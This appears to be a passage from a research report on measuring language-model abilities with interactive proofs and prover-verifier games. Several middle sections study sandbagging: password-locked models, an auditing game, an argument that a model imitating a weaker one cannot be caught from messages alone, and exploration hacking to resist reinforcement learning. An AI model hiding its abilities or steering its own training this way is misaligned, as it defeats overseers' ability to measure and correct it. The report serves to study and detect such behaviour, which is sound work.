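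The student prompt left the score at 9, but runs without a workable method fell from 24 to 18, and runs that failed despite a workable method rose from 7 to 13. An evaluator who saw only the acceptance rate would conclude that the advice had no effect. These labels may overstate the model's ability, though, because the prompt had just described a method and the model could follow its outline without knowing how to finish.

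Terra may be capable of more than 22. The expert prompt included the student's advice but not the engineer's, and Shu and colleagues report no run that combined all three. The engineer's advice added five cases by itself, so it might have helped with the expert strategies too.

An accepted proof is equally strong evidence under all four prompts. But changing the prompt more than doubled the number of accepted proofs, which is what a benchmark reports.

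### Hints that reveal an ability and hints that supply it

One MERLIN-BENCH case uses a wheel-shaped graph, a ring of points that all connect to a central hub. The model must prove that some round trip visits every point once. In the student prompt, Shu and colleagues suggest testing whether the graph belongs to a well-known family. In the expert prompt, they identify it as a wheel and recommend replacing one line of the rim with a detour through the hub. If the rim is 1–2–3–4–5–1 and the hub is H, the trip is 1–2–3–4–5–H–1.

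A model that passes with the expert prompt has shown that it can find the hub, write the program and complete the protocol, but not that it would have recognised the wheel on its own. The same is true of the sum over 384 variables described earlier, where the expert prompt reveals that every table splits into two parts, whereas the engineer's advice reveals nothing of this kind.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) drew the same distinction in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, for models that perform well only when the prompt contains a password. They required that the password give no information about how to solve the task, so any improvement had to come from an ability the model already had. Most useful hints do give such information, so an evaluator who uses them needs a further test of whether the model already had the ability.

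One test is to give the hint to a model known to lack the ability. If that model improves just as much, the improvement probably comes from the hint rather than from the ability being tested. Another is to give the model all seven expert hints for the graph cases without saying which one applies. A model that picks the right one has recognised the structure by itself, although the list still narrows its search. Neither test is difficult to run on MERLIN-BENCH.

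How much this matters depends on the evaluator's question. The 22 is more relevant to what a knowledgeable user could achieve with Terra, since such a user could write the expert prompt. The 14 is a better guide to what Terra can do when nobody knows how the instance was built.

### A guide written from experience

Shu and colleagues also tested hints that a model can write for itself. A model read records of successful and failed attempts at the certificate and interactive cases, then wrote a study guide of about 600 words. A fresh copy of that model, or a different model, had 300 seconds to study the guide before receiving a problem in Lean, Dafny or DRAT. For comparison, other runs used a guide that a model had written without seeing any records. The test used 48 problems, twice as many as the ordinary benchmark, and ran each set-up three times.

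| Model taking the test | Guide | Pass rate (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | Written without records | 64.6% (5.5) |
| Sol | Written by Sol from its records | 72.9% (9.6) |
| Terra | Written without records | 36.1% (4.3) |
| Terra | Written by Terra from its records | 43.1% (1.2) |
| Terra | Written by Sol from its records | 51.4% (6.4) |

Shu and colleagues describe all three gains as substantial. Three noisy runs could produce Sol's gain of eight points by chance. Terra's gain of 15 points from Sol's guide is harder to attribute to chance. On two outside benchmarks, *AlgoVeri* and the combinatorics problem set CombiBench, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 5.

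The bigger problem is that the table has no row for a model without a guide. In the ordinary benchmark, Terra passed an average of 12.3 of the 24 cases with real tools, or 51%. This matches its score with Sol's guide and is far above its score with the guide written without records. The comparison is rough, because half of the 48 problems were new and the study-guide runs banned specialised third-party software. Still, the guide written without records may have lowered Terra's score. Shu and colleagues warn that some of its advice, such as checking everything twice and reserving a fifth of the time, could waste effort.

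If the gains are real, the seven extra points with Terra's own guide show what Terra can do with practice, because that guide contains only what Terra learned from its attempts and the verifier's verdicts. Sol's guide may also contain things that Terra couldn't have worked out, so the gain from it needs a different interpretation.

### Abilities that a model hides

Nothing suggests that Terra was holding back. To find out which methods work on a model that does hold back, researchers build models that hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. They can then measure the true ability with the password and see how much of that ability other methods recover without the password.

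*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) concludes that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations is often enough to recover a hidden ability. Reinforcement learning, which only requires someone to be able to judge the answers, often worked too but was somewhat less reliable. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) added models whose hidden abilities were harder to recover, and compared fine-tuning with prompting and with activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals while it runs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability even in the harder models, but steering didn't. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning worked on the harder models. The paper recommends fine-tuning whenever possible.

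In all these experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding something. Taylor and colleagues made the test more realistic by splitting into two teams. The red team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, sandbagged, meaning they performed below their ability on at least one task. The other three were honest but had odd habits that might look suspicious, such as overusing double negatives. The blue team had to identify the sandbaggers. To win, it had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to both sandbaggers and at most 50% to each honest model.

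The blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal signals, but couldn't train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing Cedar and accusing all three honest models. Tossing a coin for each model would have produced 2.5 correct answers on average.

Most of these mistakes came from prompting. The team tried worked examples and sixteen other prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to do badly, and looked for unusually large jumps in performance. It expected such jumps only from sandbaggers, but some honest models improved more than Cedar did, and some improved with prompts unrelated to the task. Different honest models also responded to different prompts, so the team couldn't use its trusted reference model to learn what a normal jump looks like.

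The team then had another 80 person-hours, during which it could also train the models. It fine-tuned them on a single correct answer to a question from the test. This recovered all of Cedar's hidden performance, and the team identified Cedar with confidence. But it ran out of time to train on the only task where Oak was sandbagging, and it still suspected an honest model that had gained 10 points from the same training. The team's final score was two out of five.

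A later analysis showed that training on one demonstration would have exposed Oak as well, but would have exaggerated how much it was hiding. Oak's score rose by about 35 points after training, compared with 13 points when the researchers used the password. The exaggeration was more extreme in tic-tac-toe, where most models, including honest ones, rose to nearly 100% after seeing one winning game. The computer opponent always makes the same moves, so a model can win by copying the demonstration.

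False positives matter less to someone who only wants to know how capable a model is than to someone who wants to know whether it is deceiving them, because an evaluator measuring capability can train every model and use the higher score. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training on the task itself to remove sandbagging, and consider detection an unsolved problem. Their study had only one blue team and two sandbaggers built from the same original model. They also warn that it may be easier to elicit full performance from models with passwords than from models that sandbag for reasons of their own.

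### Why failure can't prove inability

Cedar's answers looked like those of a weaker model, and the blue team found nothing suspicious in them. No change to the questions or the verifier can rule this out completely.

Let $W$ be a weak model that lacks some ability and $S$ a strong model that has it. Suppose that at every turn $S$ can send what $W$ would have sent, with the same probabilities, and call it $S_W$ when it does so. The verifier's questions depend only on the messages so far, so the whole conversation has the same distribution with $S_W$ as with $W$. For any verifier $V$,

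$$\Pr[V \text{ concludes "unable" after talking to } S_W]=\Pr[V \text{ concludes "unable" after talking to } W].$$

A verifier that correctly recognises $W$'s inability 95% of the time will wrongly conclude that $S$ is unable 95% of the time if $S$ imitates $W$. More rounds, secret coins or unlimited computing power don't change this as long as the verifier sees only messages. $W$ can't imitate $S$ in the same way, because it can't produce the proofs that the verifier accepts from $S$.

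In practice, the imitation may be imperfect. If each message can shift the best possible test's verdict by at most 0.5 percentage points, then over 24 messages the verdicts on $S_W$ and $W$ can differ by at most 12 points. A longer game raises this limit, but the evaluator would need to know exactly how a weak model behaves to spot the difference. A model can also avoid a long conversation by failing early, for example with a malformed message, and honest models fail this way often enough that it looks normal.

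An accepted proof still sets a minimum for the model's ability, but a failure remains ambiguous, and repeating the test only partly resolves this.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is an even chance that a model has some ability. If it does, there is a 20% chance that it is hiding it, and otherwise it passes each test 60% of the time. A model without the ability never passes. After one failure, the probability that the model has the ability falls from 50% to 34%. After ten failures it is

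$$\frac{0.5\,(0.2+0.8\times0.4^{10})}{0.5\,(0.2+0.8\times0.4^{10})+0.5}\approx 17\%.$$

Further failures hardly lower the probability that the model has the ability. Ten failures make bad luck an implausible explanation, but a model that is hiding the ability would fail every time, and so would a model that gets the same bad prompt in all ten tests.

### Failures that give a model away

A model that hides an ability carelessly can reveal it by scoring worse than chance. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows this idea from neuropsychology, where clinicians use it to catch patients who exaggerate memory problems. Someone guessing on 100 four-option questions should get about 25 right. Guessing would produce a score of 10 or lower only about once in 7,000 tests, so someone who scores that low probably knows many of the answers and is avoiding them.

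The graph protocol from the beginning of this report has the same property. A prover that can't distinguish the two graphs should identify about 12 of 24 disguised copies correctly. Getting all 24 wrong is as strong evidence that the prover can distinguish them as getting all 24 right, since a guesser has a $2^{-24}$ chance of either result. MERLIN-BENCH would record 24 wrong answers as an ordinary failure. An evaluator concerned about sandbagging should therefore keep the number of correct answers as well as the verdict.

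Checking for below-chance scores only catches models that systematically avoid the right answers. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, small models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) examines whether such patterns could expose sandbagging, but acknowledges that a sophisticated model could imitate both the accuracy and the answer distribution of a model that doesn't know the answers.

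### What access to the model adds

The imitation argument assumes that the evaluator sees only messages. Evaluators with access to the weights can also train the model and test it again, as Taylor's blue team did, or examine its internal signals. In that experiment, a detector of deceptive signals correctly pointed to Cedar, but it also reacted to the honest models' double negatives, so the blue team didn't trust it.

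A more recent study, *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), suggests that training will not always be enough. The researchers built models that look for security flaws in computer code and report only those that a weaker overseer could probably have found. Their strongest model kept withholding the other flaws despite every kind of prompting they tried and some kinds of training, though they don't claim that it would resist every method.

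The hidden flaws often appeared in the model's private reasoning, which the overseer in this experiment couldn't see. An evaluator with access to that reasoning could have found the flaws by reading it. This wouldn't work on a model that can hide an ability without writing out its reasoning, and Taylor and colleagues assumed future systems might do that.

A model that still fails after training may lack the ability, or the training may not have brought it out. Oak's sandbagging on one task, for example, survived training on other tasks. But failure after training on the task itself is much stronger evidence of inability than failure in a conversation, because far fewer of the models known to have hidden abilities still fail after such training.

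### Whether competition makes a model try

A game might also give a model a reason to show what it can do, since a model that holds back in a duel will probably lose. *ZeroSumEval* (2025), a set of competitive games for language models, argues that competition gives more robust measurements, mainly because the tasks keep changing and models can't memorise them. This argument concerns test leakage and doesn't settle whether models perform as well as they can in the games.

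A simple model shows what competition would have to offer. Two equally able players each decide whether to show their full ability or hold back, and a player that shows it always beats one that doesn't. Otherwise each wins half the time. Winning is worth $w$ to a player, and revealing its ability costs it $c$. If the opponent holds back, showing full ability raises the chance of winning from 1/2 to 1. If the opponent doesn't hold back, it raises the chance from 0 to 1/2. The gain is $w/2$ either way, so a player shows its ability only if

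$$c<\frac{w}{2}.$$

Competition brings out the ability of a model that values winning and doesn't mind revealing what it can do, but such a model would probably have tried without competition. A model that cares more about hiding its ability than about winning will hold back whatever its opponent does. If two copies of one model play each other and always make the same choice, each wins half the time whether both show their ability or both hold back, so they have no incentive to show it.

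It's also unclear what a model could gain by winning a test. In the SKATE tournament, Gould and colleagues told the models they would earn one point for each valid question they set and another for each question they answered correctly. These points appeared only in the prompt and didn't affect the ranking. If they made the models try harder, that was prompt-based elicitation. As described, neither reward depended on an opponent making a mistake, so a model could have earned both by writing easy questions.

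An observer also cannot tell from the duels alone whether a player is performing at its best. In The Token Games, the low-effort GPT-5.5 entry would have looked like a much weaker model to such an observer.

### Holding back during training

When a game is part of training, winning changes the model, because reinforcement learning makes its successful attempts more likely. A model that acts to avoid being changed therefore has a reason not to win. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) uses its title to describe an agent strategically changing what it tries during reinforcement learning to influence the result.

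The training can only reinforce what the model tries. Suppose it makes 16 attempts at each problem. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, at least one succeeds on 97% of problems. If the model lowers that chance to 0.1%, at least one succeeds on only 1.6% of problems. On the rest, every attempt fails, so the training has no success to reinforce.

Jang and colleagues built models that hold back in this way to see whether reinforcement learning could still bring out the ability. On a programming benchmark, one model passed about 65% of tests normally and 20% when holding back. Reinforcement learning left the lower figure almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on good examples raised it to the normal level within about 100 steps, which fits the earlier finding that demonstrations are more reliable than rewards. Another language model could also tell these models from truly weak ones by reading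 only their outputs. That doesn't contradict the imitation argument, because these models weren't imitating a weaker one.

It is less certain that ordinary models would do this. Jang and colleagues found that current frontier models can reason explicitly about suppressing their attempts when they know enough about their training. They did so more often when they had discovered this information in their surroundings than when the instructions contained it. Jang and colleagues think the models are able to form such plans but not willing to act on them.

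In a prover-verifier game, a prover that withholds its best proofs would finish training with an acceptance rate that understates its ability. If the verifier trains on the prover's messages, as in Kirchner's experiment, it also never learns to judge the withheld proofs. A sneaky prover that withholds its best deceptions would be a worse problem, because the evaluator would overestimate how hard the verifier is to fool.

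*Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists exploration hacking in debate as an open problem. One idea in it is to let debaters extend an answer that is correct but not as good as it could be. A debater that left something out could then lose to an opponent that added it. This helps only if the opponent knows what is missing and wants to say it. Two copies of a model that both prefer to hold back would still have no reason to add it.

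### The experiment that nobody has run

No published study appears to have directly compared a prover-verifier game with prompting for recovering abilities that a model is known to be hiding. Neither *The Elicitation Game* nor *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* used a game in which a prover had to satisfy a verifier.

In the closest work, by Finke and colleagues, one method has a weaker model question a stronger one for ten rounds to get it to disclose the security flaws it found. Their early models disclosed many of the flaws, and the final one disclosed few. But the weaker model was trying to extract information, not to decide whether a claim was true, and a separate judge with the correct answers did the scoring. The final model had also been prepared for this kind of questioning, so its resistance doesn't show how other models would respond.

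A proper comparison could use several models with hidden abilities that researchers can unlock with a password and measure, along with honest models, both weak and capable. Each model would attempt the same new problems with a plain prompt and with the best available prompts, both with and without the game. A fifth set of runs would fine-tune the models on a single demonstration. Every method should be allowed the same number of model calls, and the people choosing the prompts shouldn't know which models are hiding abilities.

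The scoring also has to be the same in every condition. If the game requires a proof and the other runs require only an answer, the game will look worse simply because proofs are harder to write. The models should therefore always submit the same kind of certificate, and the same program should check it. For security flaws, the certificate could be an input that crashes the code.

The main result would be the share of the hidden ability that each method recovers. If $a_0$ is the model's score when it is hiding the ability, $a_1$ its score with the password and $a$ its score with the method, that share is

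$$r=\frac{a-a_0}{a_1-a_0}.$$

Suppose a model scores 20% with a plain prompt and 60% with the password. If it scores 32% with the best prompts, 24% with the game and 36% with both, these methods recover 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 of the hidden ability. The game would then add a tenth with either the plain prompt or the best prompts. If the score with both were still 32%, the game would add nothing beyond what the best prompts achieve. Reliably distinguishing a score of 30% from one of 40% takes about 350 problems per condition. The results would also have to hold across several models, since Cedar and Oak responded differently to the same methods.

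The honest models would show how often each method raises a score when there is no hidden ability to recover. They might also respond to a game for a different reason, because a rejection could lead a model that made a careless mistake to check its work and do better on the next attempt. A rejection gives a model that is failing on purpose no new information and no obvious reason to stop.

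## Which guarantees of interactive proofs survive with language models

The guarantees of interactive-proof theory hold when the verifier never makes a mistake and every claim has an exact meaning, even if the prover has unlimited computing power. When the prover is a language model, some of these guarantees still hold, and which ones depends mostly on whether the verifier is a program or another model.

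| Assumption or guarantee | With a program verifier | With a model verifier |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier carries out every check correctly | Holds if the code has no bugs | Fails |
| The claim has an exact meaning | Holds for the formal claim, which may differ from the intended one | Often fails |
| Soundness against every prover | Holds, by mathematical proof | Unproven; evaluators can only test particular provers |
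| Completeness | Holds for an ideal prover; evaluators have to measure it for a real one | Evaluators have to measure it, and even a perfect argument may fail |
| The prover can't predict the verifier's random choices | Holds if the prover can't get or work out the seed | Doubtful, because models have habits |
| Repetition reduces the error | Holds with fresh random choices | Holds only as far as the verifier's mistakes vary from run to run |
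| One prover can prove any claim in PSPACE | Holds for an ideal prover and a formal claim | No known theorem |

### Soundness and individual answers

A model that gets 90% of algebra questions right may still be wrong about any particular one. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) propose that the model should give an answer and then prove it to a fixed program, the verifier. The work appeared at NeurIPS 2025 as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*. Soundness is a worst-case guarantee that covers every question and every prover, while the model's success at convincing the verifier is an average over questions from some distribution $\mu$.

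Let $y$ be the model's answer to question $x$. Amit and colleagues define the model's verifiability as

$$\beta=\Pr_{x\sim\mu}[V \text{ accepts } y \text{ after talking to the model}],$$

which is the acceptance rate on questions drawn from $\mu$. The verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most $\varepsilon_s$, so $\beta$ can exceed the model's accuracy by at most $\varepsilon_s$:

$$\Pr[y \text{ is correct}]\;\ge\;\beta-\varepsilon_s.$$

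An evaluator can therefore calculate a minimum accuracy from the acceptance rate without an answer key. If the verifier accepts 60% of answers and the soundness error is $2^{-23}$, at least 59.9999% of the answers are correct.

Even with a soundness error of 5%, most accepted answers can be wrong. Suppose a weak model answers 1% of questions correctly, proves all of those answers, and gets 5% of its wrong answers accepted. The verifier then accepts 5.95% of all answers, and 83% of those are wrong. For most accepted answers to be right, the soundness error has to be small compared with the acceptance rate. This is easy to arrange with a program verifier, since five repetitions reduce an error of 5% to about three in ten million.

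The guarantee holds even if the model has read the verifier's specification, so an evaluator can publish the verifier.

The soundness guarantee does depend on the verifier's code. Amit and colleagues expect a person to prove the soundness error by analysing the specification, but the program that runs may contain a mistake that the specification doesn't. For MERLIN-BENCH, Shu and colleagues had the AI agent that wrote the verifiers test them with some invalid proofs before people reviewed each case. These precautions are sensible, but rejecting a few invalid proofs doesn't rule out a bug that would let another one pass. The chance that at least one of the verifiers has such a bug is probably much higher than one in 8 million, so in practice the code may be a bigger risk than the protocol.

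### Completeness for a real prover

Completeness guarantees that some ideal prover succeeds, but Amit and colleagues point out that the classical theory gives no such guarantee for a prover that is almost as good. A model that gets each message right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, would complete a 384-round protocol only 68% of the time. An evaluator therefore has to measure how often a particular model succeeds.

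A model can know far more answers than it can prove. Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer with 6.7 million parameters to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. A prover can show that 21 is the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 by supplying the numbers −3 and 7. The verifier checks that 21 divides both and that

$$-3\times1071+7\times462=21.$$

Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 must also divide 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071, which equals 21, so no common divisor can be larger than 21. After training on transcripts of successful proofs, the model gave the right answer almost 99% of the time but proved its answer only about 60% of the time. Training on transcripts with worked steps raised the share of answers it proved to above 95%. An evaluator who relied on the proofs before this improvement would have correctly concluded that the model was right at least about 60%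 of the time, but that bound was nearly 40 points below its actual accuracy.

According to a theorem in the lecture slides *Self-Proving Models* (Paradise, 2026), the number of transcripts needed to train a prover grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of questions on which the model may fail to convince the verifier. Halving that share takes four times as many transcripts. But the theorem assumes that the training objective is concave, which means training can't get stuck on a peak that isn't the highest one. Neural networks don't generally satisfy this assumption, so the model still needs to be tested after training.

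The measured rate also applies only to questions like those in the test. Suppose a model proves 95% of its answers on average, but a user's questions are all of a kind it fails on. With a program verifier, this user gets many rejections, but wrong answers are no more likely to pass. With a model verifier, unfamiliar questions can raise both kinds of error, as they did when Haiku judged Sonnet's answers to Humanity's Last Exam.

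### Where the power of interaction comes from

Under Shamir's theorem, a verifier can check claims whose full justification would be far too long to read, because the protocol turns logic into arithmetic. A smaller example of the sum-check protocol, this time starting from a logical statement, shows why this helps.

Take two yes-or-no variables, $x$ and $y$, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. For each setting, count how many of two conditions hold: "$x$ and $y$", and "$x$". The count is 0 for both settings with $x=0$, 1 for $(1,0)$ and 2 for $(1,1)$, so the total is 3. Multiplication can stand in for "and", which gives

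$$g(x,y)=xy+x.$$

The players calculate modulo 101, so 101 counts as 0, 102 as 1, and so on. The prover claims that the total is 3.

| Step | What the player sends | What the verifier works out |
|---|---|---|
| Prover's first message | $3X$ | $3\cdot0+3\cdot1=3$, as claimed |
| Verifier's first challenge | 7 | The new claim is $3\cdot7=21$ |
| Prover's second message | $7X+7$ | $7+14=21$, as claimed |
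| Verifier's second challenge | 5 | The new claim is $7\cdot5+7=42$ |
| Final check | Nothing | $g(7,5)=35+7=42$, so it accepts |

The logical formula "$x$ and $y$" has no meaning when $x$ is 7 and $y$ is 5, but the polynomial $xy+x$ still has a value there. The protocol's power comes from evaluating polynomials at such points.

Suppose, for example, that the verifier could choose only 0 or 1 as a challenge, and that the prover falsely claims a total of 4. The prover sends $4X$, which is correct at 0 and wrong at 1. If the challenge is 0, the prover has only a true claim left to defend, and the verifier misses the lie. If it is 1, the prover has to defend 4 instead of 3, and sends $2X+1$, which is again correct at 0 and wrong at 1. The verifier catches the lie only if both challenges are 1, which happens a quarter of the time. With 300 variables the chance would be one in $2^{300}$, because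 the prover can confine the error to a single setting of the variables.

A lie is much harder to hide if the verifier can choose any of the 101 numbers, because a lie about one setting makes the prover's polynomial wrong at almost all of them. Two different lines meet at most once, so the lie survives two rounds with probability at most $2/101$, about 2%. With 300 variables, straight lines in every round and the large prime that MERLIN-BENCH uses, the bound is about $1.3\times10^{-16}$.

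### Claims without such an encoding

A verifier checking whether a diagnosis fits a patient's symptoms can ask a doctor or a language model about a patient with a fever (coded as 1) or without one (0), but it can't usefully ask about a patient whose fever has the value 7. A language model would probably answer, but nothing would connect that answer to its answers about real patients, so the verifier couldn't use it to catch a lie.

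Nobody has found another encoding that avoids this for judgements in general, and a result in complexity theory gives reason to doubt that one exists. If computations can query a random black box, a single prover can no longer prove everything in PSPACE. A person's judgement resembles such a box because others can query it but can't write it out as a polynomial.

Two competing provers can get around the problem. For example, if the claim is that some treatment works whatever complication occurs, one debater names the treatment, the other names a complication, and the judge has to consider only that case. This doesn't need a polynomial, so it works with any black box, including human judgement. But it requires both debaters to choose the best moves, and Barnes's prime-number example showed how an honest debater can fail to find the right one.

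Another option is to translate the claim into a formal one that a program can check. The guarantee then covers only the translation. The running example in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* is a conference schedule, which counts as free of conflicts if the records show all speakers and rooms as available for their sessions and none of them has two sessions at once. One session may start just as another ends, so a speaker could be scheduled to finish in one building and start in another across town at the same moment. The formal claim would be true, but the schedule wouldn't work. The records could also be out of date, which a proof based on them wouldn't reveal.

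Suppose an evaluator translates 1,000 false claims into formal ones, and 20 of the translations are true because they leave something out. A strong prover can give valid proofs of all 20, and the verifier is right to accept them. Lowering the soundness error from one in a million to one in a billion makes no difference to these cases. Somebody has to compare each formal claim with the intended one, and if a language model does this, the test depends on a model verifier again.

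The usefulness of program verifiers depends heavily on how often task descriptions can be translated into formal specifications. Hammond and Adam-Day assume that this is impractical or impossible for their programming example. The 91% success rate in *SWE-Proof* suggests that this assumption is too pessimistic for many software repairs, though that system started from repairs that people had already written.

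### Random choices that the prover can't foresee

In the graph protocol, the verifier has to keep its coin tosses secret until the prover answers. In sum-check, the verifier can announce each random number as soon as the prover has committed to a polynomial, but the prover mustn't know the number earlier.

Suppose the prover in the example gets the first challenge, 7, in advance and claims a false total of 4. It sends $34X+86$. The values at 0 and 1 are 86 and 120, which add up to 206, or 4 modulo 101. The value at 7 is 324, which is 21 modulo 101, the same as for the honest polynomial $3X$. The prover can then answer honestly in every later round, and the verifier will accept the false total.

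In Shu and colleagues' definition of the game, the prover does not receive the verifier's random seed. In their tests, though, the prover is an agent that can write and run programs on the same machine as the verifier, so the guarantee also depends on how well the evaluator has separated the prover from the verifier.

The seed also has to be long enough. A computer normally expands a short random seed into a long series of numbers that look random. With a 32-bit seed, there are only about 4.3 billion possible series. A prover that has seen a few of the numbers could try every seed, find the one that fits and predict the rest. A good generator with a long seed makes this infeasible for any real model, although a prover with unlimited computing power, as the theory assumes, could still do it.

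Model verifiers have a different problem, because they choose their questions by habit. In *Trust but Verify*, the verifier has to question the weakest sub-claim, and a prover might learn which ones it tends to consider weak. Suppose an answer has five sub-claims, one of them false. A verifier that picks one at random questions the false one 20% of the time. If a verifier picks the last one only 2% of the time, a prover can put the false one there and avoid being questioned about it 98% of the time. A program could pick the sub-claim at random instead, which would remove the habit, but the model would still make mistakes in judging the reply.

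### When repetition stops helping

Suppose a model verifier accepts 20% of wrong claims. An evaluator could run the verifier five times on each claim and accept the claim only if the verifier accepts it every time. If each run has the same 20% chance of accepting any given wrong claim, independently of the other runs, the evaluator would accept $0.2^5$, or 0.032%, of wrong claims.

Now suppose that a tenth of the wrong claims fool the verifier every time. For the average to be 20%, it must accept the others one time in nine. Five checks then leave

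$$0.1\times1+0.9\times\left(\tfrac19\right)^5\approx10.0\%,$$

about 300 times as many as before. A hundred checks would still leave 10%. A prover that can choose which claims to make could stick to those and succeed every time.

The average error rate is therefore not enough to predict how much repetition will reduce the error. If the verifier accepts a wrong claim $x$ with probability $e(x)$, it accepts that claim in all $k$ independent runs with probability $e(x)^k$. The average over wrong claims, $\mathbb{E}[e(x)^k]$, is at least $(\mathbb{E}[e(x)])^k$, and for $k>1$ the two are equal only if every wrong claim is equally likely to fool the verifier. A program verifier does not have this problem because its error bound applies to each false claim individually. Running the small sum-check protocol twice with new random numbers reduces the bound for any false total from $2/101$ to $4/10{,}201$,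 about 0.04%.

An evaluator can test for this with two runs on each claim. If 1,000 wrong claims are all equally likely to fool the verifier, 40 should pass both times. In the example where a tenth always succeed, about 111 should pass both times. The test again requires a set of claims known to be wrong.

Repetition also has a cost for true claims. If the verifier rejects 10% of them in each check, only 59% pass five independent checks.

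Some evidence suggests that models' mistakes repeat. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested models such as gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on families of school mathematics problems and found that their failures were systematic rather than random. By concentrating on the problems where failures were likely, they could measure reliability with up to 156 times fewer runs. They tested solvers, not verifiers, and none of the models they name is near the current frontier. But a prover could use the same kind of search to find wrong claims that a verifier accepts.

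*Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* (2026) is more optimistic about repetition, arguing that the correlation between errors fades over repeated calls if each call starts without memory of the others, though nobody knows how quickly. The correlation seems unlikely to fade for mistakes that come from what a model has learned, because a new session clears the conversation but leaves the weights unchanged. Sonnet's eight samples were also wrong about one time in twelve even when they all agreed, which counts against the argument.

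The same paper concludes that language models have no bound on their error per query, because they are open-ended systems without a fixed criterion of correctness. The conclusion is probably right, but the reason doesn't apply to a verifier, whose verdict on a definite claim is either right or wrong. The problem for a verifier is instead that nobody has shown how to limit its error on every individual claim.

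### Conditions for a verifier that makes mistakes

In 2025, Zhang and Sedoc described conversations between a person and a language model as interactive proofs, but assumed an ideal verifier and independent rounds. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, which they wrote with Foster in 2026, replaces these assumptions with three probabilities. Each must hold whatever has happened in the conversation so far:

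- A false claim passes a correctly executed check with probability at most $q$.
- The verifier executes the check correctly with probability at least $c$, whatever the prover has just said.
- An honest prover gives an adequate response with probability at least $a$.

In the worst case, a false claim passes every check that the verifier gets wrong. The chance that it passes a round is then at most

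$$\bar q=1-c\,(1-q).$$

The verifier keeps a score $M$, which starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies $M$ by $1/\bar q$, and a failed check ends the review with a rejection. The verifier accepts once $M$ reaches $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the maximum allowed probability of accepting a false claim.

If the claim is false, the score $M$ grows by a factor of $1/\bar q$ with probability at most $\bar q$ and otherwise falls to zero, so it can't rise on average. Since it starts at 1, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The rounds don't need to be independent, because $\bar q$ limits the chance of passing each round given everything that came before. The verifier can also stop as soon as the score is high enough.

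If the review needs $K$ checks and the same bounds hold for each, a true claim passes with probability at least $(ac)^K$. If the verifier is an algorithm and $(ac)^K$ is sufficiently higher than $\delta$, the protocol is an interactive proof in the ordinary sense.

The paper applies this to a person checking the product of two matrices. The person can multiply them directly or use Freivalds' test, which involves multiplying both the original matrices and the claimed product by a random list of zeros and ones and comparing the results. A wrong product passes at most half the time, so $q=\tfrac12$. The targets are to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones.

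| Method | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least | Meets both targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% | No |
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% | Yes |

The direct method is exact, but in this example the person does it correctly only 93.8% of the time. The random checks are easier, and the person does each one correctly about 99.2% of the time. All these figures are assumptions. When the paper halves the assumed mental load of the direct multiplication, that method also meets both targets.

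The conditions are hard to meet in the conference schedule example. Suppose the schedule has 100 requirements, only one of them violated, and the organiser checks a random requirement in each round with 90% reliability. Then $\bar q=0.991$, and the score reaches 20 only after 332 passed checks. The organiser in the paper has time for 20 checks. Even with unlimited time, the guaranteed chance of accepting a correct schedule would be at most $0.9^{332}$, or practically zero. The method is useful only if each check is fairly likely to expose a false claim and the verifier rarely makes mistakes.

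### Why these conditions don't rescue model verifiers

The new conditions require a limit on the error for every false claim, but not independence. If the verifier accepts some false claims with probability 1, no $\bar q$ below 1 is valid.

An evaluator who used the average error instead would get a false guarantee. In the earlier example, the average is 20%, so two passed checks would raise the score to 25, enough to accept at $\delta=5\%$. But about 11% of wrong claims would pass both checks. The paper states that an average success rate is not evidence for these bounds and acknowledges that it offers no way to obtain them from free conversation. Its simulations with model verifiers don't use the scoring rule.

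The bound on the verifier's reliability is especially hard to justify for a language model because it has to hold even against a prover whose replies are accurate but deliberately confusing.

A design that mixes random tests with a model's own questions could keep part of the guarantee. Suppose that in each round a program has a 50% chance of running a random test that catches a false claim at least half the time, and otherwise a model chooses its own question. Even if the model's questions never catch anything, a false claim passes each round with probability at most 0.75, so its chance of passing eleven rounds is below 5%. The model can use about half the rounds to follow up on anything suspicious without weakening this limit, as long as its questions can't change the claim. This design only works for claims that have such a random test.

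The guarantee also covers only one review of one claim. If the prover can revise rejected answers and has up to six attempts in total, each with a 5% risk that a wrong answer is accepted, the overall risk could be as high as 30%. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the evaluator would have to limit it to about 0.83% per attempt, which takes more checks and makes correct answers more likely to be rejected.

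### Complexity classes and real players

A protocol's complexity class doesn't measure the skill of the models that play it. Hammond and Adam-Day note that the class depends on which strategies the players may use, and IP = PSPACE assumes a prover with unlimited computing power. A language model with ten minutes and a computer can succeed only on instances that are small or have a shortcut, as the sum over 384 variables does.

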